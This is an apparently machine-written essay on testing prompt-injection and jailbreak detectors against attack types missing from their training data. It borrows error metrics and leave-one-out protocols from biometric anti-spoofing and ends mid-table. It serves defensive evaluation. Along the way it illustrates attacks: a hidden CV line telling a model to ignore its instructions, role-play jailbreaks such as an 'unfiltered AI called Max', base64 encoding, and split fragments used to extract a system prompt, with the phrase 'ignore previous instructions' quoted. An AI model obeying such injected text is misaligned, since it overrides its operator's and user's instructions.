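# Evaluating prompt attack defenses against attack types absent from the test set

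## Prompt attacks, their defenses and the problem of new attack types

A large language model continues the text it is given, which is called the prompt. The prompt usually combines instructions from the company that runs the application, a request from the user, and often documents, web pages or emails that neither of them wrote. A prompt attack is text anywhere in the prompt that is meant to make the model break its own rules or the instructions of the company or user. The term covers both prompt injection and jailbreaks.

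The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. In direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a translation app might instruct its model to translate whatever the user types into French, and a user might type a request to skip the translation and write a limerick about cats. The injection works if the model writes the limerick. In indirect injection, the attacker plants text in something the model will read later, without using the application themselves. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate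 for interview.

A jailbreak targets the restrictions on what a model may output. For example, when a children's homework helper refuses to swear, a pupil might ask it to play a pirate captain who swears constantly. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks from injections by the weakness each attack uses. Jailbreaks try to get past the model's safety mechanisms, while injections rely on its inability to tell trusted instructions from untrusted data. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies, defines a jailbreak prompt more broadly, as anything that tries to violate the model's constraints or its ranking of whose instructions come first. This definition includes many injections. A jailbreak can also arrive inside a document, by indirect injection. Two datasets with different labels may therefore contain much the same attacks.

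Databases once had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the typed text as an instruction. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. They predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language model applications, for the third year running. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few clean cases reach a public database because teams work hard to stop injections. That is plausible,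 though hard to check from outside.

### Kinds of defense

A detector labels an input as attack or benign before or while the model processes it. Many detectors are small language models that developers have fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples of attacks and benign inputs. Hong and colleagues classify detectors by what they check: the incoming prompt, the model's internal computations, or the output before anyone receives it. The crudest detectors block known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against this approach because an attacker can rephrase endlessly. A trained detector handles rephrasing better, but it still learns from examples. NIST adds that attackers can target the detector too, and that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

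Developers can also train the model itself to resist attacks, by fine-tuning it on examples of refusal or teaching it to prioritize the operator's instructions over anything it reads in a document. Such a model does not flag attacks separately, so testers usually measure its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal against the whole system.

The remaining approach is to assume that some attacks will get through and to limit the damage. One rule, which David C credits to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. A model that reads email from strangers then gets only the tools its owner would give a stranger. OWASP likewise advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary. Such designs limit what the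 application can do, but they don't have to recognise an attack, so new attack types weaken them less. New attack types are mainly a problem for detectors and fine-tuned models, which learn from examples.

### Two errors, one threshold

Developers of a detector normally divide their labelled prompts into three parts. They train the detector on the training data and use the validation data to make choices such as when to stop training or how sensitive to make the detector. They hold back the test data until the end, to estimate how well the finished detector will do on prompts it has not seen. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the researchers combine three public datasets, split the pool in this way, and then also run the detector on three further datasets chosen to differ from the pool.

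A detector can miss an attack (a false negative) or flag a benign prompt (a false positive, or false alarm). Most detectors output a score and flag prompts that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks.

Suppose a detector scores prompts from 0 to 1, with higher scores for prompts that look more like attacks. It gives five attacks scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five benign prompts scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

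| Threshold | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every possible threshold. The vertical axis is the share of attacks caught, and the horizontal axis is the share of benign prompts flagged. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve as one number, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt. Here the attack scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 22/25, or 0.88. A perfect detector would get 1, and random guessing would get about 0.5.

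The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold, but it is less informative about how a detector will perform in use. An operator has to pick a single threshold and accept the errors it produces. The AUC also gives weight to thresholds no operator would choose, because they are so low that the detector would flag most ordinary users.

### What a random split hides

Researchers commonly get test data by shuffling the whole dataset and setting aside a tenth or a fifth of it. The detector has not trained on those exact prompts, but it has usually trained on other attacks of the same types. An attack type is a class of attacks made by the same method, such as writing the malicious instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. If a dataset holds 300 encoded attacks and a researcher reserves a random tenth of the data, about 30 of those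 attacks land in the test data and about 270 stay in training.

Training and test prompts often share wording as well as attack type, because researchers generate many attack prompts from templates. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built 300 encoded attack prompts from thirty combinations of six opening phrases and five encodings. If those prompts were split at random, nearly every test prompt would closely resemble one in the training data. When Akhi randomly split the part of the dataset meant for training, 70.1% of the reserved prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. The detector labelled every reserved prompt correctly, but its accuracy was 75.5% on a test set in which most of the attacks belonged to types withheld from training.

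A classifier can also use a prompt's source to guess whether it is malicious. Fomin points out that many collections are entirely malicious or entirely benign. A classifier trained and tested on the same collections can learn that anything formatted like a company email from the Enron archive is harmless, and score well without learning much about attacks. Published detectors have reached AUCs above 0.99 in tests of this kind.

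Collecting more prompts does not necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large set of prompts from a red team (people or programs assigned to attack a system) may be one attack repeated thousands of times, and that training on more such attacks left AI agents easier to hijack. A single well-known public dataset is not enough either, since each tends to cover only one part of the problem. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses separate datasets for injections typed directly as prompts, injections hidden in documents, role-play jailbreaks, and benign prompts that contain typical attack words.

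Suppose the operator in the numerical example sets the threshold at 0.50, and attackers then start using a type absent from the training data. Five such attacks score 0.65, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15, so the detector misses four of them. The false-alarm count doesn't reveal the problem, because the benign prompts have not changed. Across the old and new attacks combined, the detector misses five of ten, and this 50% rate hides the difference between the familiar type (20% missed) and the new one (80%).

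A detector that scores well on a random split may still have learned something general, and some detectors do work on attack types absent from their training data. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector, AdvGuard, that its developers retrained four times, each time leaving out one family of attacks and testing on it. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the withheld attacks on average and raised no false alarms. All four families, however, aimed to make a model reveal its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. How well such a result predicts performance on other new attack types depends on how different the families were. A random split cannot distinguish a detector like this from one that has memorised templates, because both would score near 100%.

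### Known, unseen and unknown attacks

Face recognition researchers faced this problem earlier. A printed photo held up to a face scanner is an attack at the input, like a planted sentence, and the scanner has to distinguish it from a live face. Early methods looked for signs of life such as blinking. They failed completely once attackers cut the eyes out of the photo or played a video on a screen, according to Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing*. Later methods caught photos and screens but did worse on custom 3D masks, and makeup brought further variants. Researchers in biometrics call this work presentation attack detection (PAD) and a genuine input bona fide. They came to routinely withhold attack types from training and report missed attacks for each type (APCER) separately from false alarms (BPCER).

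In a footnote, Liu and colleagues distinguish unseen attacks from unknown ones. Neither type appears in the training data, but the designers know about unseen types and could have tailored their method to them, whereas they have not heard of unknown types. The footnote then calls both unknown, but the distinction is worth keeping for prompt attacks. A developer who has read about base64 attacks can add a decoding step to the detector without a single base64 example in the training data, and good results on base64 then reflect that foresight as much as any general ability. If the developers used examples of a type to set the detector's threshold, that type is no longer unseen, even if the detector never trained on it.

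Whether an attack type is unseen also depends on the detector. An encoding that one developer withheld from training may be common in another's data, so a tester who downloads a detector without a record of its training data cannot safely call any attack type unseen.

A tester may therefore be asking one of three questions about the same defense. One is how well it handles new examples of known attack types, which a random split measures reasonably well. This is worth measuring because many real attackers copy attacks that are already circulating.

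A detector can also be judged by how well it handles attack types missing from its data. A tester can measure this for a known type by withholding it from that data. Types nobody knows about are harder to test because nobody can deliberately include them. The best a tester can do is keep the detector's designers from knowing which attacks the test will use, for instance by having outsiders choose them or by using attacks published after the detector was finished. NIST holds that a defense's worth depends on how well it resists unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones. It notes that many new defenses look powerful until someone tries a type of attack their designers did not foresee.

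The last question is how well the defense holds up against an adaptive attack, which is developed against that particular defense. The attacker tries a prompt, sees whether it passes, changes it and tries again. In a fixed test set, each attack counts once, and catching 95% of them is a good result. But an adaptive attacker may need only one prompt that the same detector misses, and can keep looking for one. Testing on withheld attack types cannot replace testing against an adaptive attacker, because nobody chose those types to exploit the detector's weaknesses. Fomin treats testing on unfamiliar data and testing against adaptive attackers as complementary checks to run before deployment.

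## How biometric anti-spoofing measures unfamiliar attacks

ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (second edition, 2023), is an international standard for counting and reporting errors in tests of anti-spoofing systems. Testers who follow it calculate a separate error rate for each method of attack and do not assume that the rate for one method holds for another. The standard covers only attacks at the sensor, such as a mask in front of a camera. It does not prescribe any kind of detector or address the security of the whole system.

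### Species and series

A presentation attack instrument is what an attacker shows the sensor, such as a printed photo, a silicone finger or an altered fingertip. ISO/IEC define a species as a class of instruments that share a production method but have different biometric characteristics. Fake fingerprints cast in the same way from the same material, each with a different ridge pattern, form one species. If they all have the same ridge pattern, they form a series. Testers often call the production method a recipe.

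If a laboratory casts fifty silicone fingers from one person's print (a series) and the detector catches all of them, the result shows that the detector can handle that recipe with that print. Casting fingers from fifty people (a species) would show whether the result holds for the recipe in general, although differences between the people would also add variation.

For prompts, an attack type corresponds to a species. A thousand different malicious requests encoded in base64 would resemble a species, while a thousand near-copies of one encoded request would be closer to a series. ISO/IEC uses "attack type" more broadly, to include the species, whether the attacker wants to impersonate someone or avoid recognition, how closely anyone supervises the sensor, and how the attacker interacts with it.

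### Why each species gets its own error rate

To measure how often a face recognition system confuses two people, a laboratory recruits volunteers who are representative of the expected users. Recruiting more volunteers, or different ones, should not change the error rate much. ISO/IEC argue that attacks are different because there may be no representative set of attack types, or "species", to test. A fake finger's behaviour depends on its material, age, thickness, moisture and temperature, and on the proportions of the mixture. A tester could easily define tens of thousands of species from the materials already available. Proper statistics would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still would not carry over to the next set of new materials.

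ISO and IEC warn that testers cannot assume that error rates measured with one set of fakes apply to another. Differences between species, meaning groups of fakes made from the same recipe, are systematic, while differences within a species are largely random. Testing more fakes of a familiar species reduces the random error but does not show how well the system detects other species. The number of presentations a test needs therefore grows in proportion to the number of species of interest.

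Error rates also depend on the tester's skill. According to ISO/IEC, an error rate above zero proves only that an instrument can succeed. Someone more skilled might get a higher rate with the same recipe, and practice might raise it further. Even slight changes to a system's hardware or software could make earlier measurements useless. ISO/IEC therefore don't promise that different laboratories will reproduce each other's error rates, or that rates from similar tests are comparable. For security evaluations, they consider it reasonable to assume that the attacker always makes the best possible fake. Under that assumption, the result is a guaranteed minimum detection rate, but only for the species in the test.

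### The error rates

The attack presentation classification error rate, APCER, is the share of attacks of one species that the detector passes as bona fide:

APCER(s) = missed attacks of species s ÷ all attacks of species s

The bona fide presentation classification error rate, BPCER, is the share of genuine presentations that the detector flags:

BPCER = flagged bona fide presentations ÷ all bona fide presentations

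To summarize the species, ISO/IEC take the worst one rather than the average. They do this within a given attack potential, a measure of an attacker's capability that takes in knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation:

APCER(AP) = the highest APCER(s) among species within attack potential AP

The idea of attack potential comes from the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. Almost anyone can print a photo, but making a convincing silicone mask takes skill and money. An operator protecting a phone may care only about easy attacks, while one protecting a border may also have to consider difficult ones. Reporting the maximum at each level of attack potential lets both operators find the figure they need.

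Adding species to a test can raise the maximum but never lower it. A vendor that tests against three species will therefore tend to report a lower maximum than one that tests against thirty, even if their detectors are identical, so the maximum means little without the list of species tested. A species with very few samples can also produce a high maximum by chance.

### When the average and the worst case disagree

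ISO/IEC use two example systems to illustrate the choice of summary statistic. Testers present each of ten attack species 100 times, for 1,000 attacks in total. System 1 catches every attack from nine species and none from the tenth. System 2 misses 15% of the attacks from each species.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, species 1 to 9 | 0 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Missed, species 10 | 100 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
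| Pooled error | 10% | 15% |
| Highest APCER | 100% | 15% |

System 1 has a lower pooled error, but System 2 has a better worst case. For security, ISO/IEC prefer System 2, because an attacker who learned about the tenth species could defeat System 1 every time. They would prefer System 1 if something prevented attackers from using that species, because it would then miss nothing, while every remaining species would still sometimes get past System 2. System 2's 15% miss rate is also not very reassuring if the attacker can try again. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success against it is about 80%.

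Grouping results by attack potential makes this condition explicit. If the tenth species requires a specialist workshop and the other nine do not, the highest APCER for attackers without a workshop is 0% for System 1 and 15% for System 2. For attackers with a workshop, it is 100% for System 1 and 15% for System 2. An operator can then choose a system based on who is likely to attack.

The pooled error also depends on how many attacks of each species the testers included. If they had presented the tenth species only 10 times, System 1 would have missed 10 of 910 attacks, or 1.1%. If they had presented it 900 times, System 1 would have missed 900 of 1,800, or 50%. System 2 would have missed 15% in both cases. The same applies to a pooled score on a prompt attack test set, where the mix of attack types may reflect little more than which attacks were easy to generate.

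### The detector and the whole system

APCER describes the detector alone. In a verification system, which checks whether people are who they claim to be, a fake must get past the detector and also match the enrolled person closely enough. ISO/IEC therefore define a separate rate for the whole system, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, or IAPAR:

IAPAR(s) = accepted impostor attacks of species s ÷ all impostor attacks of species s

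Suppose an attacker presents 100 silicone fingers. The detector passes 20 of them, but the matching software rejects 15 of those because the ridges are too blurred. The detector's APCER is 20%, and the full system's IAPAR is 5%. A low IAPAR could come from a good detector, a strict matcher or badly made fakes. A prompt that gets past a detector can also fail if the model refuses to follow it, so a detector's APCER and a system's attack success rate are not interchangeable.

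A system could achieve an IAPAR of zero by rejecting everybody. The 2023 edition added the relative IAPAR, which is the sum of the IAPAR and the share of genuine users rejected at the same threshold, so a system that rejects everybody scores 100%.

Some attackers want the system to reject them. ISO/IEC call them concealers and give the example of someone who is compelled to unlock a device and obscures their own features so that it stays locked. For concealers, the relevant rate is the share of attacks that end in rejection, so testers have to know the attacker's goal before they can count successes.

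### Combining the two errors

APCER and BPCER both change with the threshold, so researchers often want a single number for comparing detectors. One such number is the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal. But the EER can make a detector look better prepared for a new attack type than it is.

In the earlier numerical example, the detector with a threshold of 0.50 misses one familiar attack in five and flags one benign prompt in five, so its equal error rate for familiar attacks is 20%. At the same threshold, its APCER for the new type is 80%. The equal error rate for the new type is 40% because it is calculated at a lower threshold, about 0.27, where the detector misses two of the five new attacks and flags two of the five benign prompts. An operator who had never seen the new type would have no reason to choose that threshold.

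The average classification error rate (ACER) is the mean of the two errors at whatever threshold the researchers have chosen:

ACER = (APCER + BPCER) ÷ 2

At the original threshold of 0.50, the detector's ACER on the new type is (80% + 20%) ÷ 2, or 50%, the same as for a detector that flags nothing. The failure therefore shows up in ACER at a preset threshold, but not in the equal error rate. However, ACER gives equal weight to missed attacks and false alarms, and does not show how much each contributes. An ACER of 20% could mean that both error rates are 20%, or that the detector misses 40% of attacks and raises no false alarms.

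Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff-IrisPAD* that the 2017 edition of the ISO/IEC standard deprecated ACER, but they still report it so that readers can compare their results with earlier work. Lorenz, George and Marcel also use ACER as the main measure in *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough*, a benchmark of 32 image models. They set the threshold at the point where the two error rates are equal on the development data, and apply it unchanged to the test data.

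Another option is to fix the APCER and report the resulting BPCER. *CPG-PAD* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of genuine faces flagged when the detector misses 10%, 5% and 1% of attacks, as BPCER10, BPCER20 and BPCER100. In the numerical example, missing no more than one in five of the new attacks means flagging two in five benign prompts. This makes the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms easy to understand. But researchers need examples of the new attack to find the threshold, so the figure describes how well the scores separate attacks from genuine inputs. It does not predict the errors of a detector whose operator set the threshold before the attack appeared.

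### Withholding one attack type at a time

These rates measure performance on unfamiliar attacks only if researchers keep some attacks out of the training data. In *An Anomaly Detection Approach to Face Spoofing Detection*, Arashloo, Kittler and Christmas (2017) introduced an early protocol for face recognition that tests detectors on attack types absent from training. They also suggested training on genuine faces alone and treating anything unusual as an attack. In a comparison of 20 systems, this approach did no worse than the usual one of training on both genuine faces and attacks.

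The protocol covered only printed photos and replays on screens, but results still varied. When Liu and colleagues followed it two years later, an older detector had an area under the curve of 99.5% on high-resolution videos from one dataset. The same detector scored 47.7% on printed photos from that dataset, slightly worse than guessing. Their own method scored between 81.6% and 99.9% over nine tests.

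To cover a wider range of attacks, Liu and colleagues built a dataset called Spoof in the Wild with Multiple Attack Types (SiW-M). It contains 968 attack videos of 13 types and 660 live videos of 493 people. Besides prints and replays, the types include five kinds of mask, three kinds of makeup and three kinds of partial covering, such as paper glasses. Some attackers try to pass as another person, while others try to hide who they are.

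In leave-one-attack-out testing on SiW-M, researchers train a detector on 12 of the 13 attack types and 80% of the live videos, then test it on the withheld type and the remaining 20% of the live videos. Nobody appears in both sets of live videos, so the detector cannot succeed by remembering faces. The researchers repeat this until they have withheld each type once.

Liu and colleagues assumed that nobody has examples of a new attack to tune on, so they set a threshold from the training data and kept it at 0.2 in all 13 runs. The table gives the APCER for each withheld type, both for their method and for a detector that three of them published in 2018.

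| Withheld type | 2019 method | 2018 detector |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on a screen | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| Printed photo | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Half mask | 0.7% | 27.7% |
| Silicone mask | 24.5% | 18.2% |
| Transparent mask | 58.6% | 97.8% |
| Paper mask | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Mannequin head | 3.8% | 16.2% |
| Obfuscation makeup | 73.2% | 100.0% |
| Impersonation makeup | 13.2% | 18.0% |
| Cosmetic makeup | 12.4% | 16.3% |
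| Funny Eye (a covering over the eyes) | 17.0% | 91.8% |
| Paper glasses | 17.0% | 72.2% |
| Partial paper covering | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| **Mean APCER** | **17.1%** | **38.3%** |
| **Mean BPCER** | **16.6%** | **8.9%** |

The 2019 method's mean APCER across the 13 attack types was 17.1%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points. Few types were near the mean. Six had an APCER below 4%, while transparent masks and obfuscation makeup, which hides the wearer's identity, reached 58.6% and 73.2%. Without those two types, the mean would be about 8%. A different selection of 13 types could easily have produced a very different mean, and averaging so few types adds statistical uncertainty as well.

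Liu and colleagues examined the detector's internal representations of the videos to see why some attack types were harder to detect. Live faces were closer to obfuscation makeup, transparent masks, Funny Eye and paper glasses than to the other attacks. Withheld prints were grouped with the replays and silicone masks in the training data, so the detector classified them as attacks. The 0% on printed photos may therefore be due in large part to training on replays. Withholding prints and replays together would have been a harder test, because a result for a withheld type depends on which related types remain in the training data.

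### Reading the SiW-M comparison

The new method's advantage over the 2018 detector is less clear than the mean APCER suggests. It missed fewer than half as many attacks, but it flagged almost twice as many live faces. The equal error rates, which don't depend on the preset threshold, were nearly the same, at 16.1% for the new method and 17.0% for the old. On paper glasses, the older detector had the lower equal error rate, 18.6% against 20.5%. Much of the difference in missed attacks may come from where the 0.2 threshold fell within each detector's range of scores.

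Liu and colleagues reply, in effect, that methods should be compared at the preset threshold. The threshold needed to reach the equal error rate varied considerably between attack types, and an operator facing an unknown attack has no data for finding it. On their preferred measure, ACER at the preset threshold, the new method scored 16.8% and the old one 23.6%. This is a good reason to prefer the new method for practical use, but weaker evidence that it has learned a better way to tell attacks from live faces.

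The comparison also disadvantaged the 2018 detector because Liu and colleagues had used it to select difficult examples. They recorded print and replay videos when the detector labelled them live, and chose some live videos that it labelled as attacks. Its errors on those parts of the dataset partly reflect this selection.

The designers were also somewhat familiar with one of the 13 types, Funny Eye. They compared versions of their method on the Funny Eye test, including four ways of combining two scores, and kept the version that did best. The detector they tested on Funny Eye was trained without any videos of it, but the results still influenced the design, so the 17.0% for this type is probably optimistic. The other 12 types offer cleaner evidence, at least on this point.

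The procedure also trains 13 different detectors, which flagged between 8.5% and 29.3% of live faces at the same threshold. An operator would presumably deploy a fourteenth detector, trained on all 13 attack types, which the 13 runs do not test. The per-type results are therefore evidence about the training method, and the deployed detector's false alarm rate must be measured separately.

### Withheld face attacks in 2026

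By 2026, researchers were building face anti-spoofing detectors on models pretrained on very large image collections. Zhang and colleagues started from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, and used the SiW-Mv2 dataset, a successor to SiW-M with 14 species of attack. They trained on 13 species and tested on the remaining one, repeating this until each species had been held out. Their main measure was the half total error rate, which, like ACER, averages the two error rates.

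The mean error over the 14 species was 1.02%, compared with 3.03% for a simpler detector built on CLIP and 9.40% for the dataset's own baseline. The error on obfuscation makeup, the worst type in 2019, was 0.77%. At least some of this apparently dramatic progress is surely real.

The 2026 errors are not directly comparable with those of 2019. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for this measure using scores on the test data, as is common in their field, and they acknowledge that this may make the results too optimistic. For tests on withheld datasets, they also tried a threshold set on validation data, and the mean error rose from 2.08% to 2.28%. They did not report the same check for withheld species, where the scores might shift more.

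Results at a fixed APCER are more revealing. When the detector could miss only 1% of attacks, it flagged 6.65% of genuine faces on average, but 57.47% for Funny Eye and 22.61% for cosmetic makeup. No other species exceeded 7%. When it could miss 5% of Funny Eye attacks, it flagged only 3.83% of genuine faces. The high rate at 1% therefore came from the few hardest attacks, which the detector scored as more genuine than over half of the genuine faces. An attacker who discovered what those attacks had in common could reliably evade the detector.

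It is also harder than it was in 2019 to tell which attacks are new to a detector. CLIP was pretrained on 400 million image–text pairs from the web, which could well include people in masks, heavy makeup and novelty glasses. The withheld species were absent from the anti-spoofing training data, but CLIP may already have been trained on something similar. The same doubt applies to prompt attack detectors built on pretrained language models.

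### Withheld iris attacks in 2026

Pretraining helped much less with irises. In *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models for Open Set*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested five large pretrained image models, including CLIP, on iris attack detection. They tested each model with its parameters frozen and again with light additional training, which gave ten configurations. They withheld four categories in turn from a collection of 81,024 near-infrared images: textured contact lenses, paper prints, synthetic irises and diseased eyes.

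For textured contact lenses, all ten configurations had an equal error rate of about 50%, no better than guessing. The rates ranged from 41% to 52% for paper prints and from 32% to 50% for synthetic irises. At a threshold that let through 5% of the attacks, every configuration flagged at least two-thirds of the genuine eyes as attacks, whichever category was withheld from training, so none would be usable against the withheld attacks.

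The diseased eyes are an odd choice of attack. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that these images are not spoofing attempts, but use them to test how detectors handle unusual inputs. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, a patient who looks into the scanner in good faith is making a bona fide presentation, so flagging that patient would be a false alarm. The results for this category show whether a detector notices abnormal eyes, not whether it catches unfamiliar attacks.

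In the same study, one configuration, DINOv2 with additional training, had an equal error rate of 50% when the researchers withheld all textured lenses from training, but 3.5% when they withheld only NDCLD13, a dataset of textured lenses and genuine eyes. Other datasets with textured lenses remained in training, including one from the same university and the same two sensor models. The detector could recognise familiar attacks in a new dataset, but not a new type of attack.

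In the tests on withheld attack types, Anand and colleagues also held out the genuine images that accompanied each type, so part of the collapse might have come from unfamiliar genuine eyes rather than unfamiliar attacks. The protocols do not separate a new attack type from a new source of data as cleanly as their names suggest.

Models can also do badly on new datasets. Lorenz and colleagues found that most of their 32 face models had an ACER below 2% when trained and tested on the same dataset. When they tested on a different one, every model's average ACER was between 19.8% and 42.6%. The datasets contained mainly variants of photos and replays, so differences in cameras, lighting and the details of the attacks were enough to cause large errors. A model that does well on a new dataset may still fail on a new attack type, and vice versa.

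In iris tests, additional training often helped with withheld datasets, but it raised DINOv3's equal error rate on synthetic irises from 35% to almost 50%. Anand and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more sensitive to the particular attacks it has seen. A developer who tested the change only on familiar attacks could make the detector worse at catching new ones without noticing.

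### Training without any attacks

One way to keep a detector from becoming too specialised in known attacks is to leave attacks out of its training, as Arashloo and colleagues had proposed for faces. Sharma and colleagues tried this with irises by training a model to restore degraded images of genuine irises. They expected the model to restore attack images less accurately, so they treated a large restoration error as evidence of an attack.

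They also set the threshold without using any attacks. They chose a value that about 10% of the genuine irises in the validation data would exceed, and didn't change it afterward. On the test data, the detector flagged 11.19% of genuine irises. This false alarm rate applies to every attack type because there is one detector and one threshold. An operator could set a threshold the same way before knowing anything about future attacks.

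The APCER varied widely by attack type. It was 0.98% for artefacts, 4.45% for images of dead people's irises, about 40% for electronic displays, 47% for prints, and over 82% for both contact lenses and computer-generated irises. Sharma and colleagues attribute the worst results to how closely these attacks resemble genuine iris texture. A detector trained only on genuine irises has little basis for rejecting attacks that look like them.

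They also trained five conventional detectors on attacks, leaving out one type at a time. When contact lenses were left out, the detectors missed 96% to 99% of them. When artefacts were left out, they missed 72% to 87%, while the model trained on genuine irises missed fewer than 1%. The conventional detectors did better than that model on attacks combining a print and an electronic display, missing at most 7.3% compared with 39.64%. Their training data still included prints and displays as separate types, so the combination was hardly new to them.

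Sharma and colleagues conclude that modelling only genuine irises is the more robust approach to unseen attacks. Their results support this for some attack types and contradict it for others. The conventional detectors also raised fewer false alarms, flagging at most 4.9% of genuine irises, so the approaches were not compared at the same false alarm rate. A fairer test would adjust all the detectors to flag the same share of genuine irises, then compare how many attacks of each type they miss.

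This detector's APCER also depends on how the results are summarized. It is 49.84% when all 50,612 attack images are pooled, but about 37% when the eight attack types are weighted equally. The two differ because the pooled figure gives great weight to the many contact lenses, prints and generated irises, and almost none to a type with only 106 images. The worst type, computer-generated irises, has an APCER of 82.73%, which is the most relevant figure if an attacker can choose the type.

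## Deciding what counts as a separate type of prompt attack

Every per-type error rate in the face and iris tests depends on a list of attack types drawn up beforehand. If Liu and colleagues had counted their five kinds of mask as one type, they would have withheld all five together, and the detector would probably have missed more of them. Anyone testing a prompt attack detector must also draw up such a list before measuring anything, but has less to base it on, because prompts can't be sorted by physical materials such as silicone or latex.

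### From fake fingers to text

In biometrics, a species is a set of fakes that are made the same way but differ in content. In a prompt attack, the content is what the attacker wants the model to do, and the production method is whatever the attacker does to get the model to comply. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study of how attackers construct prompt injections, separates the two where the text allows it, splitting each attack into a reusable template and a payload, the words that state the request.

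Suppose an evaluator combines one template, which tells the model to play an unfiltered AI called Max, with one request to reveal the system prompt. A program then produces 1,000 versions by changing the greeting and punctuation. A detector might catch all of them by reacting to the words "system prompt". If the evaluator puts 100 different requests into the template, the detector can no longer rely on those words, but it can still react to the name Max. To learn much about how well the detector handles role-play attacks in general, the evaluator needs many requests and many role-play templates, preferably by different writers.

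Large public collections can contain many prompts that share a template or come from the same tool. LLMail-Inject was a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. Damianakis and Psounis excluded it from their main sample because its near-duplicate templates would have dominated the counts. Hong and colleagues assembled 445,752 jailbreak prompts, 28% of which are labeled with a single attack tool, ReNeLLM.

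Hong and colleagues advise researchers who compare attacks to apply each one to the same set of requests. This advice also applies to tests of detectors. If every base64 attack contains a request for malware and every role-play contains a request for insults, a difference in the detector's error rates on the two could come from the attack method or from the request.

### Five ways to divide attacks

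Grouping attacks by technique is the closest equivalent to the species used in biometric testing. Withholding base64 attacks from training, for example, tests whether the detector recognises a malicious instruction in an unfamiliar encoding. The training data still contains the same requests and entry channel, and often the same phrases around the encoded part.

An evaluator can also divide attacks by goal. Withholding every attempt to steal data from the training set tests whether the detector has learned more than a list of dangerous topics. But the training set still contains all the techniques, used for other goals, so a detector that reacts to "ignore previous instructions" will catch any data theft attempt that starts with that phrase.

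Dividing attacks by entry channel means, for example, training on attacks in user messages and documents and testing on attacks in tool output. This tests whether the detector can recognize attacks in unfamiliar surroundings, since the wording of the attack may be identical. Damianakis and Psounis regard poisoned tool descriptions and planted memories as new channels for familiar constructions. The placement of benign text also matters, because a detector can learn to treat anything in a certain position as malicious. Akhi guarded against this by placing both malicious and benign instructions inside quoted documents and after them. A rule that guessed from position alone was right only 54.4% of the time.

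Withholding a language tests whether a defense trained on English attacks also works in that language. Templates and requests often stay the same in translation, and a base model that knows both languages may represent the two versions similarly. The evaluator also needs benign prompts in the withheld language to measure false positives. In Akhi's test, a published detector from the company deepset caught all eight attacks written in other languages or a mix of languages, but it also flagged seven of the eight benign prompts in the same category.

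Finally, evaluators can divide attacks by the tool that generated them. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply, while PAIR uses one language model to write and revise jailbreaks against another. Withholding a tool's attacks tests whether the detector depends on patterns in that tool's output. However, two tools may produce similar text, and one tool may use several techniques. Damianakis and Psounis therefore classify a tool's output by its form, so they usually group GCG's strings with other meaningless strings. Hong and colleagues also label attacks by the search procedure.

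Grouping attacks by technique is the best default for testing an input detector, because the detector receives the text but not the attacker's goal or software. The evaluator should still record the other four properties for each prompt, because a split by technique may also be a split by language or tool.

### One attack in three taxonomies

Published taxonomies offer ready-made lists of techniques, but they differ. Suppose a user gives a model two fragments, "reveal your sys" and "tem prompt", and tells it to join them and obey the result.

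NIST sorts attacks first by what the attacker wants to compromise, so this one is an attack on privacy. In a separate list of jailbreak techniques, NIST places such splitting under "word transformation". Hong and colleagues sort first by the attacker's access to the model, either through its public interface or to its internals, and then by mechanism. They would classify this attack as decomposition. Damianakis and Psounis ignore goal, channel and search method, and sort by which part of the text the attacker changed to make the model comply. Splitting makes the instruction harder to inspect, so it belongs to obfuscation, one of their six classes.

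| Taxonomy | Category of the split prompt | Other attacks in that category |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Word transformation | Synonyms, Pig Latin |
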